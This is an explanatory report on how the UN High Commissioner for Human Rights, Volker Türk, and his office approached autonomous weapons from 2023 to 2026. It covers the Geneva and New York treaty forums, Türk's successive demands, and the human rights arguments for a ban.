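# The UN human rights office and Volker Türk on autonomous weapons, 2023–2025

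## The weapons, the human rights office and the two UN forums

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and his office have joined the call for binding international rules on these weapons. States, not Türk or his office, make such rules. They meet on the subject in Geneva, where the parties to an arms treaty decide by consensus, and in New York, where the UN General Assembly decides by majority vote.

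### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, but many share the one used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war and helps people affected by war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects one or more targets and applies force to them without human intervention.

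After a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape or radar signals. The weapon compares these readings with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing it should hit, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when something matches. The person who switched it on did not choose the specific target and does not know exactly when or where the strike will happen. According to Davison's explainer for the ICRC, *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user.

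The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do some of the guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, the systems that protect tanks from rockets, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. Apart from mines, militaries have mostly used such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians, and the ICRC notes that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Most supporters of a treaty do not want to ban the whole category, partly because it includes equipment that armed forces have relied on for years. They favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

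A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition as long as a person chooses the target and decides to fire, even if the aircraft can fly itself or lock on to a target that somebody has already chosen. But the classification depends on the software rather than the aircraft, and Davison reports that militaries are interested in giving armed drones the ability to apply force autonomously. The ICRC also excludes decision support systems, which analyse data and may recommend targets to a person, who then decides whether to attack.

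The definition of these weapons remains in dispute. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to UN members, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the Geneva working group on these weapons, listed what delegations could not settle: whether to include existing defensive systems, what part a human operator must play, and how to treat weapons that are not lethal (official UN titles use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems"). He asked whether taking a device out of its box before use counts as human intervention. He thought it probably did not, but he had no agreed wording for where to draw the line.

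### What the High Commissioner can and cannot do

The UN General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner in December 1993. The founding resolution, 48/141, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994), makes the High Commissioner the UN official with principal responsibility for human rights, under the direction and authority of the Secretary-General. The Secretary-General appoints the High Commissioner, with the Assembly's approval, for a four-year term that can be renewed once.

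The High Commissioner is an adviser and advocate who makes recommendations to UN bodies, talks with governments, gives advice and technical help to states that request it, and reports on this work every year. The mandate includes an active role in preventing human rights violations throughout the world, which is broad enough to cover a weapon that few armies yet use against people. The High Commissioner has no vote in any body of states and no authority to negotiate treaties for states or bind them. In the resolution that set out this mandate, the General Assembly reserved decisions and policy for itself and two other bodies of states, the Economic and Social Council and the Commission on Human Rights. The Human Rights Council, which has 47 elected member states, replaced the commission in 2006.

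The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is the part of the UN secretariat that the High Commissioner heads. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, describes it as supporting the High Commissioner and providing the secretariat for the Human Rights Council and for the expert committees that monitor human rights treaties. The Council, which is often confused with OHCHR, consists of governments, and its resolutions record their decisions. Because OHCHR consists of UN staff, a statement by Türk does not commit any government.

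Türk's first term formally began on 12 October 2022, and according to UNCTAD's *Spotlight intervention by Volker Türk, United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2024) he took up his functions on 17 October. He is Austrian, and Austria sponsored the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but he answers to the Secretary-General, not the Austrian government. On 24 July 2026 the Assembly voted 144 to 10, with 13 abstentions, to reappoint him until October 2030, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk as UN human rights* (2026). The United States had tried to postpone the vote, and Russia had proposed to keep him only until the end of 2026.

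### Two bodies of law

International humanitarian law governs how parties to a war may fight, including whom and what they may attack. International human rights law sets out what states owe individuals in peace and in war, starting with the right to life.

A sensor that recognises the shape of a man with a rifle would find the same target in a war and in a city at peace, but the law on killing him differs. If he is an enemy soldier asleep in a house with a rifle beside him, humanitarian law generally allows the other side to attack him because he is a combatant. The attackers must still take precautions, and they must not attack if they expect harm to nearby civilians that would be excessive for the military advantage. If he is a suspected robber asleep with a rifle in a city at peace, human rights law allows the police to use lethal force only when nothing less would protect somebody's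 life. He threatens nobody while he sleeps, so they have to try to arrest him.

Human rights law continues to apply in war. For killings in combat, lawyers mostly interpret its ban on arbitrary deprivation of life in light of humanitarian law, so the two bodies of law often lead to the same answer on a battlefield. They differ more in policing, border control and the handling of protests. The ICRC examines autonomous weapons under three humanitarian rules: distinction (attack only military objectives), proportionality and precautions. It expressly leaves law enforcement and human rights law outside its analysis because its mandate concerns armed conflict, which does not imply that it considers human rights law irrelevant. OHCHR's mandate covers both armed conflict and situations outside it.

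### Geneva: consensus under the weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980. It consists of a framework treaty and, so far, five protocols, each covering a particular type of weapon or its effects; one bans blinding lasers. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be a sixth protocol. The convention has 128 parties, and in den Bosch stressed that they include all the major military powers.

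The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. Since 2017 they have done so through a Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name is a meeting of state delegations. International organisations, the ICRC and campaign groups may attend and speak as observers, but only the parties make decisions.

They decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) blames this rule for the lack of results and accuses a handful of military powers of using it repeatedly to block treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch helped found the Stop Killer Robots campaign, so it is not a neutral source, but its account of how the rule works is not in dispute. In den Bosch defended the slower method, arguing that a quick agreement without the militarily significant states would be worth less than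 a later one that included everyone. Each point seems right but incomplete, since consensus gives the states most likely to build these weapons a reason to keep taking part but also lets any of them block a decision.

Because the group's present mandate needed consensus, its wording lets both supporters and opponents of a treaty sign up. In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding political declaration. In den Bosch said that agreeing a legally binding instrument goes beyond the mandate. The group was to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, and in any case to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

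Its working draft, the "rolling text", had five parts when he described it in 2025: a characterisation of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability. The outline has a heading for humanitarian law but none for human rights law, because the convention rests on humanitarian law and concerns weapons in armed conflict. For the same reason, the Geneva talks hardly deal with law enforcement cases like that of the police officer outside the robber's house.

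### New York: a majority in the General Assembly

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, including the dozens of states that have never joined the CCW. Each has one vote, and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters are non-binding recommendations, but it can start a process that ends in a treaty, which then binds the states that choose to join. Some governments dislike the Assembly route because it can produce such a treaty. In the official record of a committee meeting of the UN General Assembly (2023), Cuba's delegate complained that states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by a premature vote, before the negotiations were complete.

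Disarmament resolutions go through two votes, and news reports often confuse them. The First Committee, which includes every member state, votes on the draft in the autumn. The full Assembly, or plenary, votes some weeks later, and only that vote adopts the resolution.

The first resolution on autonomous weapons passed the committee on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The plenary adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, while Niger, which had voted against in November, abstained. Judging by the UN General Assembly's roll call, the drop of twelve votes in favour mostly reflects states not voting rather than lost support. Thirteen states that had voted yes in committee, including the Bahamas and Malawi, did not vote in the plenary. Only Madagascar and South Sudan switched from yes to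 abstention.

The UN General Assembly affirms in the first paragraph of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) that international law applies to autonomous weapons systems, in particular the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. It later takes note of an October 2022 Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies, which the Council had adopted by consensus. Both passages are in the preamble, which gives the resolution's reasons and background. Human rights are not mentioned in the numbered paragraphs, where the Assembly asks for action.

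Some states still objected to the wording. According to the committee record, Russia criticised an "undue focus" on human rights and ethics and said it would vote against the paragraph on the Human Rights Council resolution. Iran said that it supported human rights in principle but that the subject did not belong in First Committee documents. The United States voted for the resolution but opposed both treaty negotiations at that stage and any process parallel to the CCW. The resolution does not call for a treaty, and the 152 votes for it should not be counted as votes for one.

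The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to submit a report the following year with states' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical challenges posed by autonomous weapons and on the role of humans in the use of force. In a separate paragraph, it also asked him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. Belarus, Mali and Russia opposed that paragraph when the committee voted on it separately. The report came out in 2024, and OHCHR was among the contributors.

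The Assembly adopted a further resolution, 79/62, on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The committee vote on 5 November had been 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. India moved from opposition to abstention. The UN General Assembly's roll call shows that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained, although all six had voted yes a year before. The roll call does not record reasons, but Ukraine is at war with Russia and the other five are close by.

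The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) keeps the reference to human rights law and adds one to international criminal law. It also notes the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a legally binding instrument on the two-tier model. In diplomatic language, to "note" a call is to acknowledge it without agreeing to it.

The Assembly decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all member states, international organisations, the ICRC and civil society. They took place in May. Participants were to discuss the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the Geneva group had not examined in detail. This gave them room to raise human rights law that the CCW's narrower mandate did not. But the consultations had to complement and support the work in Geneva, and the chair of the Geneva group would brief the participants.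 Because the consultations were informal, they could not adopt anything.

The General Assembly adopted a third resolution on 1 December 2025, by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) describes it as calling on the CCW to complete its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". After three years of majority votes in the Assembly, the drafting remained with the CCW in Geneva, which works by consensus.

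## What Türk and his office have asked for

The available evidence does not establish that Türk or his office (OHCHR) made a specific demand on autonomous weapons from 2023 to 2025, whether for a ban, a treaty or a deadline. OHCHR did brief governments in New York in May 2025. Türk's best-documented demands date from 2026. In June he told the Human Rights Council that states must require human control by law, in September he joined calls for an urgent ban, and in November he asked states to agree a treaty.

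### 2023 to 2025: little on record

News reports of Türk's 2026 statements do not mention any earlier call by him for a ban or a treaty. In June 2026 he said that the UN had warned against these weapons for many years, but the Secretary-General and other UN officials had also issued such warnings, so the remark does not show when Türk himself made any such call.

This is weak evidence that Türk was silent. He addresses the Council several times a year on many subjects. His September 2026 speech covered artificial intelligence, Ukraine, Iran, Gaza and the West Bank, and the passage on autonomous weapons took up only a small part of the news report. A sentence or two on the subject in 2023 or 2024 could easily have gone unreported, so this evidence doesn't establish whether he demanded a treaty in those years.

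### The Secretary-General's 2024 report

The obvious place to look for a written OHCHR position is the Secretary-General's report of July 2024 (A/79/88), which the General Assembly had requested in resolution 78/241. On 1 February 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked all member and observer states, and the other bodies listed in the resolution, for their views. The report's two annexes reproduce the views received by 25 May. The disarmament office was to post later ones on its website in their original language.

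The first annex contains individual replies from 43 states, including Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel. That count includes the State of Palestine, which is an observer. The annex also has a reply from the European Union and two joint replies, one from 22 mostly Latin American countries and one from a group of 14 that includes Kazakhstan, Nigeria and the Philippines. The second annex has the ICRC's reply and 28 entries from civil society, including Amnesty International and Africa Teen Geeks.

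The contents list of neither annex includes OHCHR or any other UN agency, although the invitation covered international organisations. The published report therefore does not confirm that OHCHR contributed. If the office did send a submission, it is not in the printed annexes and is hard to find through web searches. Without that text, there is no basis for crediting OHCHR with particular arguments or recommendations in 2024.

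The body of the report records that states raised human rights concerns and included human rights law in their list of the law that applies to these weapons. These passages are governments' views and aren't evidence of OHCHR's influence, because the report's summary sections cover only the submissions from states. They would not have included an OHCHR reply even if one had arrived in time.

### The New York briefing of May 2025

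Alex Moorehead of OHCHR briefed the informal consultations in New York on 12 May 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists him first among the speakers on legal considerations. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation that supports a treaty. Its list of speakers does not show what Moorehead said or whether he recommended a treaty.

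The programme listed separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations. A speaker from the UN's humanitarian coordination office opened the humanitarian session, followed by one from the ICRC. OHCHR opened the legal session, so the consultations treated human rights as a question of law, not only of ethics. The Geneva draft does not give human rights law a comparable place.

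Nine states spoke after the two legal briefings: El Salvador, Guatemala, Costa Rica, the Netherlands, Austria, Mexico, Algeria, Ireland and Russia. Human Rights Watch (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main powers that have repeatedly blocked proposals for treaty negotiations in Geneva. All four spoke that day in the session with the chair of the Geneva working group, but only Russia appears among the speakers in the legal session. The other three may have attended without speaking. Most of the states that treaty supporters most need to persuade therefore did not respond to the legal case, at least in that session.

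### 15 June 2026: human control and accountability

Türk told states at the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 15 June 2026 to "update legal frameworks to require human control and ensure accountability", according to an AFP report carried by Space War, *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. He also asked them to consider the moral and legal questions, agree on a common approach that protects civilians, and recommit to diplomacy.

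These words contain no call for a treaty or a ban. A "legal framework" could be a treaty, national legislation or an army's own rules. In *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones*, Ford (2026) reported for the German broadcaster DW that Türk had called for a treaty on unmanned drones, similar to those on chemical weapons and cluster munitions, but this is Ford's paraphrase, and the article quotes no such call. Türk may have made it in a part of the speech that neither outlet quoted, but the quoted words support only a demand for human control and accountability.

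The reference to "unmanned drones" also makes it unclear whether he meant autonomous weapons or drones in general. Much of the reported speech concerned drone warfare in general. Türk said his office had documented drone strikes in Sudan that killed more than 1,000 civilians between January and May 2026, and he said drones were creating "a new circle of hell" in several other conflicts. Neither report identifies the drones in Sudan as autonomous. A drone whose pilot chooses the target falls outside the ICRC's definition, so these deaths are not evidence of what happens when a machine selects the target. A treaty on all unmanned drones would also be much broader than one on autonomous weapons.

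Many governments can accept a demand for "human control" because it does not specify what that control requires. In the 2024 replies that the UN General Assembly document summarises, states listed several things it might require. People would need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law. They would also need to be able to exercise judgement, restrict the types of target, limit how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates, and change its mission or switch it off. Several states added that nominal human input, which makes no real difference to how the weapon selects or attacks a target, was not enough. At least one respondent argued that a focus on "meaningful human control" was not useful.

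It is unclear from Türk's reported words in June whether he would require a person to approve each strike. For example, a soldier might launch a munition that can search only one valley for twenty minutes, can attack only tanks, and can be called back. She does not choose which tank it hits. Some governments would call that human control, while others would want her to approve each strike.

### 7 September 2026: a ban

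By September he was asking for a prohibition. Global Issues' *AI* (2026), a reprint of a UN News story, covers his speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September. Türk said he was "horrified" by reports alleging that fully autonomous drones deployed by Russia had killed three Ukrainians the month before. Global Issues adds that Ukraine has also reportedly tested such weapons.

He then joined calls for the "urgent prohibition of weapons that can take lives without human involvement". AFP's Japanese-language report, *ウクライナに「殺人ロボット」投入報告、国連人権トップが規制求める* (AFPBB News, 2026), gives the same demand. Türk also called for binding rules and independent oversight of artificial intelligence more broadly, but those remarks concerned AI companies and the systems they build, not the details of the weapons ban.

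Taken literally, the ban Türk asked for would cover any weapon capable of killing someone without human involvement, including some that armies have used for decades. In their 2024 replies, several states argued that certain automatic air and missile defences should not count as lethal autonomous weapons, because they are defensive and their software follows fixed rules rather than estimating probabilities. Türk did not address such systems in the reported passage. He may well have had only weapons like the reported drones in mind, since a short passage in a long speech leaves little room for exemptions.

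The word "join" could mark a new position, but officials also use it when repeating a call they have made before, so it doesn't show how long Türk had held this view.

### 13 November 2026: a treaty with two prohibitions

The most detailed demand came in a press statement by Türk, which OHCHR issued on Friday 13 November 2026, three days before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva. Haberler's *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026), a Turkish news report, describes the statement as a call for states to agree urgently on binding international rules. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), a UN News reprint, reports that Türk asked for a treaty and named two kinds of weapon to ban.

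Türk wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, "either by design or in practice", as well as weapons whose functions and effects human users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control. He said this was urgent because the technology was developing quickly and such weapons could soon become widely accessible. He also said that human judgement and responsibility must remain at the centre of decisions to use force.

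Both prohibitions are open to interpretation. Global Issues paraphrases them, so its wording is only a rough guide, but the exact terms would matter in a treaty. The words "in practice" seem meant to cover weapons that were designed to attack vehicles but are used against people. It is less clear whether they also cover a weapon that attacks a military truck and kills the driver. If they do, few autonomous weapons would remain legal beyond those used against targets such as missiles and uncrewed equipment.

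"Fully" is a demanding standard as well. Engineers can test how often image-recognition software mistakes a tractor for a tank, but they generally cannot fully explain why it made a particular mistake. Read strictly, the second prohibition could therefore rule out most weapons that rely on such software to choose targets, even fairly accurate ones. A looser reading would require only that users understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do where they plan to use it.

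### How the demand changed during 2026

The demand became stronger between June and September, and more precise by November. A drone that recognises human shapes and attacks them would need human control under the June wording, but the September and November wording would ban it. A munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar, and can kill the radar's crew, would also need human control under the June wording. The September wording would ban it if nobody takes part in the attack. Under the November wording, whether it is banned would depend on what "in practice" means and how well its users understand the weapon. The November wording would probably allow a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but the September wording could ban it if it could hit a crewed aircraft.

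The legal form Türk asked for also changed. In June he spoke of legal frameworks. In September he spoke of a prohibition but did not say, in the reported passage, how states should adopt it. In November he asked for a treaty. This does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind. The Human Rights Council, which heard the first two speeches, does not negotiate weapons treaties. The November statement addressed states that were about to discuss a possible instrument at the CCW, so it made sense to be specific about what should go into one.

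The reported killings in Ukraine are another plausible reason for the stronger language, since Türk referred to them just before he called for a ban. He was also reappointed in July, between the two speeches, and may have felt freer to speak after that vote, though the reports do not connect it with the change.

All three statements, as reported, omit some of what a treaty would need. Türk named weapons to prohibit, but he did not set out the rules that the two-tier approach also requires for autonomous weapons that would remain legal. He called for urgency without giving a date, although Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had called on states in October 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026.

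## The human rights argument for a treaty and who makes it

In his reported statements, Türk makes demands but gives little legal reasoning for them, and most of the reasoning comes from others. Christof Heyns (2013) put much of it before the Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Heyns was a South African law professor whom the Council had appointed to report on unlawful killings as an independent expert, not as OHCHR staff. Human Rights Watch has since developed the argument in the most detail. The argument begins with the right to life and is stronger for police work than for war.

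### The right to life

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty of 1966, forbids the arbitrary taking of life. Two UN standards for police help to explain what "arbitrary" means outside war: a code of conduct from 1979 and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms from 1990. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, takes three tests from them. A killing by police has to pass all three:

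- Force must be necessary. Police may use firearms only against a grave danger to people, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
- Lethal force must be a last resort. Officers have to try less extreme means first, including persuasion and negotiation, as far as the situation allows.
- Force must be proportionate to the threat. An officer may not shoot a fleeing shoplifter, even if shooting is the only way to stop him.

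Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon would misread cues about whether someone is dangerous because it does not understand people's intentions. For example, a camera can identify a kitchen knife held by a man in the street, twenty metres from the nearest person, but whether he is dangerous depends on things such as what he is shouting, whether he is ill and whether he is walking towards anyone. The weapon could not judge how much force a fast-changing situation called for, or talk the man into putting the knife down. It might make things worse, since people may not know how to behave in front of an armed robot, and the robot could mistake their fear for aggression.

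Much of this argument is a prediction about technology, and parts of it look weaker than they once did. Software now interprets images and holds conversations well enough that it is no longer safe to assume that a machine cannot communicate, though it is unclear whether one could calm a frightened man with a knife.

The argument is stronger when it concerns the burden of proof. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who interpret the covenant (and a different body from the Human Rights Council), wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless they establish that such use conforms with the right to life. Heyns also placed the burden on those who want to deploy the weapons. On this view, a government has to show that its own machine passes the three tests, and critics need not show that no machine ever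 could. Companies already sell software to detect weapons on video, but that is only a small part of what a government would have to show. Such a rule would permit any machine that passed, which is a drawback for campaigners.

### A man who may be surrendering

Suppose an armed robot guards a road and fires at anyone its cameras identify as carrying a rifle. A man steps out of a house holding a rifle above his head.

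On a battlefield, the robot's side may attack an enemy soldier even if he threatens nobody. Once he clearly shows that he intends to surrender, he is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, and it is illegal to attack him, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The same rule protects a soldier whose wounds leave him unable to fight. The robot therefore has to recognise a surrender, which Heyns expected to be difficult for robots. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) also gives surrendering and wounded combatants as cases that a machine may not be able to handle. A soldier holding a rifle overhead could be surrendering, or he could be lifting it clear of a fence. If his intention isn't clear, humanitarian law may still allow the robot to shoot him.

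If the same man is a robbery suspect in a police operation, whether he is surrendering matters much less, because the police have no general permission to shoot him. While the rifle points at the sky he is not about to kill anyone, so officers must hold their fire, even if he shouts that he will never give up. They should take cover, order him to put the rifle down and keep talking to him. They may shoot him if he lowers it towards a bystander and nothing less would protect her. If he drops it and runs, they must not shoot unless his escape would put lives in grave danger, whereas an enemy soldier who runs away without surrendering remains a lawful target.

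The soldier can therefore be killed because of an unclear gesture, while the suspect should survive one. "Proportionate" also means something different in each case. In humanitarian law it concerns harm to civilians, so the soldier's own life is not counted. In human rights law it concerns how the force used compares with the threat the suspect himself poses.

Heyns acknowledged that a robot could be more careful than a frightened soldier, because it can wait until somebody fires at it. He thought that a robot set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law. In police work, even that restriction would often not be enough, because police may shoot to save lives and a robot is not alive. If the suspect is firing only at the robot and nobody else is in range, it is hard to see how killing him could be necessary.

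Human rights law and international humanitarian law have mostly the same rules about killing in combat, so the right to life gives a soldier who is fighting little protection that he did not already have. Proponents of a treaty need other human rights arguments to show that human rights law adds something on the battlefield.

### Dignity, discrimination, privacy and remedy

The argument from dignity applies to soldiers as much as to suspects. Heyns argued that a human being somewhere has to decide to kill and take responsibility for each life lost, and that a machine cannot do this because it is not mortal and has no morality. He called this an overriding consideration, meaning that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, no improvement in accuracy makes it right. He also cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that a killing no human decided on is arbitrary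 by nature and so violates the right to life.

One difficulty for the dignity argument is that soldiers have long killed people they never see. An artillery crew shelling a trench does not consider the worth of each man in it. Proponents can answer that the crew at least chose that trench at that moment, but somebody also chose to switch on the autonomous weapon and where to put it. The disagreement is about how closely a human decision has to be connected to each death, and an appeal to dignity does not settle that. Heyns had another reason for keeping people involved, which is easier to accept. Soldiers sometimes spare enemies whom the law allows them to kill, and a machine built to meet the legal minimum never would.

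Discrimination is easier to measure. Human Rights Watch cites a test of three commercial programs that classified people's gender from their faces. None misclassified more than 0.8 percent of light-skinned men, but one misclassified over 20 percent of darker-skinned women, and the other two over 34 percent. These figures date from 2018 and do not come from weapons, so they are poor evidence of how a new targeting system would perform. But they show that a program with a low average error rate can still have a high one for a particular group.

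Disabled people face a similar risk. The Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee, 18 independent experts who carry out studies for the Council, warned in *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2025) that software could mistake a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon. Human Rights Watch describes a researcher's test of a model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards. With more data, it made the same mistake with higher confidence.

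The privacy argument concerns how governments build the weapons. Software that recognises people needs large amounts of data about them, and Human Rights Watch expects governments to collect it through mass surveillance. Any such interference with privacy must be necessary and proportionate. The group draws on two OHCHR reports on privacy rather than weapons. A 2014 report by the High Commissioner explained this test, and a 2021 report concluded that blanket, indiscriminate retention of data fails it.

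Privacy is a weak basis for a treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. Some of these weapons, such as munitions that search for enemy radar, need no personal data, while targeting software that only advises an officer may need a lot of it but would fall outside the treaty.

States must also give victims a remedy, which includes investigating unlawful killings, prosecuting those responsible and providing reparations. Human Rights Watch argues that when a machine kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to prosecute. Commanders are responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, but they can hardly foresee a decision that the machine's designers cannot explain. A lawsuit against the manufacturer may also fail, since US law shields military contractors from many claims over defective designs.

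This "accountability gap" is real but narrower than the name suggests. A person who uses an autonomous weapon to commit murder is still guilty of it, and a state is still responsible for the unlawful acts of its forces. Heyns proposed several ways to reduce the gap, such as assigning responsibility before deployment, fitting the weapons with recorders and reviewing the footage after every lethal use. He added that if a weapon made it impossible to hold anyone responsible, its use should be considered unlawful.

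### From a moratorium to a treaty

In 2013 Heyns recommended that the Human Rights Council call on every state to declare a national moratorium on activities including the testing, production, acquisition and use of autonomous weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. He did not ask for a treaty banning the weapons, and he left open what the framework should contain. He also recommended that the Council invite the High Commissioner to convene a panel of experts in fields such as law, robotics, military operations and ethics, which would report within a year.

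*Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes Heyns as the first UN official to raise the alarm. His own report partly credits his predecessor, who had called for an expert group on robotic weapons in 2010. But Heyns brought together most of the arguments that campaigners still use. He also included several that their opponents use, writing that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge and that they do not rape.

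Ten years later, in October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly urged states to negotiate new rules by 2026 and to "act now to preserve human control over the use of force", as quoted by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Guterres repeated the deadline in the conclusions of his 2024 report to the UN General Assembly (A/79/88). The treaty he proposed would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate with no human oversight or control and that armies could not use lawfully under humanitarian law, and it would regulate all others.

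This is the two-tier approach, and its effect depends heavily on how states define the prohibited tier. Taken literally, Guterres's "and" means that the ban covers only weapons that fail both conditions. A weapon that operated without human control but could comply with humanitarian law would be legal, subject to regulation. He may not have intended this, because in the same conclusions he wrote that machines with the power to take human lives "should be banned by international law". He also called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that states must not cross, but he did not list it as a separate prohibition.

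The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more specific about which weapons to ban. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate, and people would have to supervise them. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, its submission for the 2024 report, gives legal and ethical reasons for a binding instrument, and the ethical reasons are close to the argument from dignity. At the New York consultations in May 2025, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned against accepting "a world in which machines can choose who lives", according to Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report*.

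In August 2026, with no negotiations under way, Guterres and Spoljaric issued a second joint appeal. They asked states to begin negotiating immediately and described the review conference in November as the clearest way to do so. In effect, the deadline for finishing a treaty had become the deadline for starting negotiations. The appeal refers to humanitarian law, ethics and accountability, but never to human rights law. Guterres's 2024 conclusions mention human rights law, but mainly as existing law that states should obey. Neither text uses it as a basis for deciding which weapons to ban.

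The Advisory Committee gives human rights law a much larger role. The Council requested the committee's study in October 2022 and discussed it on 25 September 2025. In that discussion, India's *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2025) took note of the study and recalled the country's earlier concerns. The committee examined military technology in general, from design and data collection to use. The study therefore includes companies as well as armies, and even the mining of nickel and cobalt, which the committee links to the right to a healthy environment.

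The committee also describes a legal dispute about a ban. Supporters rely on the Martens clause, an old provision of humanitarian law under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people in cases treaties don't cover. Others think the clause supports only regulation, and some doubt that it has much legal force. Raja (2025), in *HRC's "think tank" holds its 33rd session from 17 to 21 February*, reports that a February 2025 draft identified a lack of international standards spelling out what existing human rights law requires of states and others when they use these technologies. That is a good reason to write such standards, but states could do so without a treaty.

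### Police and borders

Human rights groups have concentrated on the situations that the Red Cross leaves out. Amnesty International (2024) explained that much of the debate had been about military use and humanitarian law. It based its submission to Guterres on the UN standards for police, which require officers to serve the community and protect people against illegal acts. Amnesty treats policing as more than a stricter set of rules about when to shoot, because an officer also has a duty to protect the suspect. A machine that can only detect and fire cannot carry out that duty.

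Protests are an especially hard case for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that a peaceful crowd may push, block traffic, wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and that a few violent people do not make everyone around them violent. It also fears that people would stay at home if they knew a government had such weapons, even if it never used them. In 2020 the Human Rights Committee wrote that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people taking part in an assembly. Its 2018 position on the weapons in general had allowed an exception for those that a state shows to be lawful.

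There is less published evidence on borders. Human Rights Watch cites a 2020 report in which a UN expert on racism warned about biased prediction software in immigration as well as policing. The NHRI Digital Rights Alliance's *Protecting human rights from military technologies*, a submission to the Advisory Committee by staff of national human rights institutions, also covers border control. The most concrete example is in Heyns's report, which describes armed guard robots with infrared sensors to detect people, which South Korea had placed in the demilitarised zone facing North Korea. According to Heyns, human operators controlled the robots, but the robots also had an "automatic mode".

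An infrared sensor detects a soldier and a refugee in much the same way. The border between the two Koreas is unusual because they have never signed a peace treaty. At an ordinary border, a person who crosses illegally threatens nobody's life, and guards who shot her for crossing would violate her right to life. Programming a machine to fire at anyone who crossed would result in the same violation at every crossing.

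A CCW protocol that regulated only use in war could leave police free to use a weapon that soldiers could not. Human Rights Watch therefore wants states to negotiate a treaty that applies in all circumstances, in a forum that decides by vote. But a broader mandate does not guarantee more attention to human rights. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) reports that human rights law remained largely marginal in a UN exchange on military AI, even though the General Assembly had given that exchange a broader mandate.

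### Where the human rights office fits in

Heyns, the Human Rights Committee and the Advisory Committee all reached their views independently of OHCHR, so their arguments are not automatically the office's.

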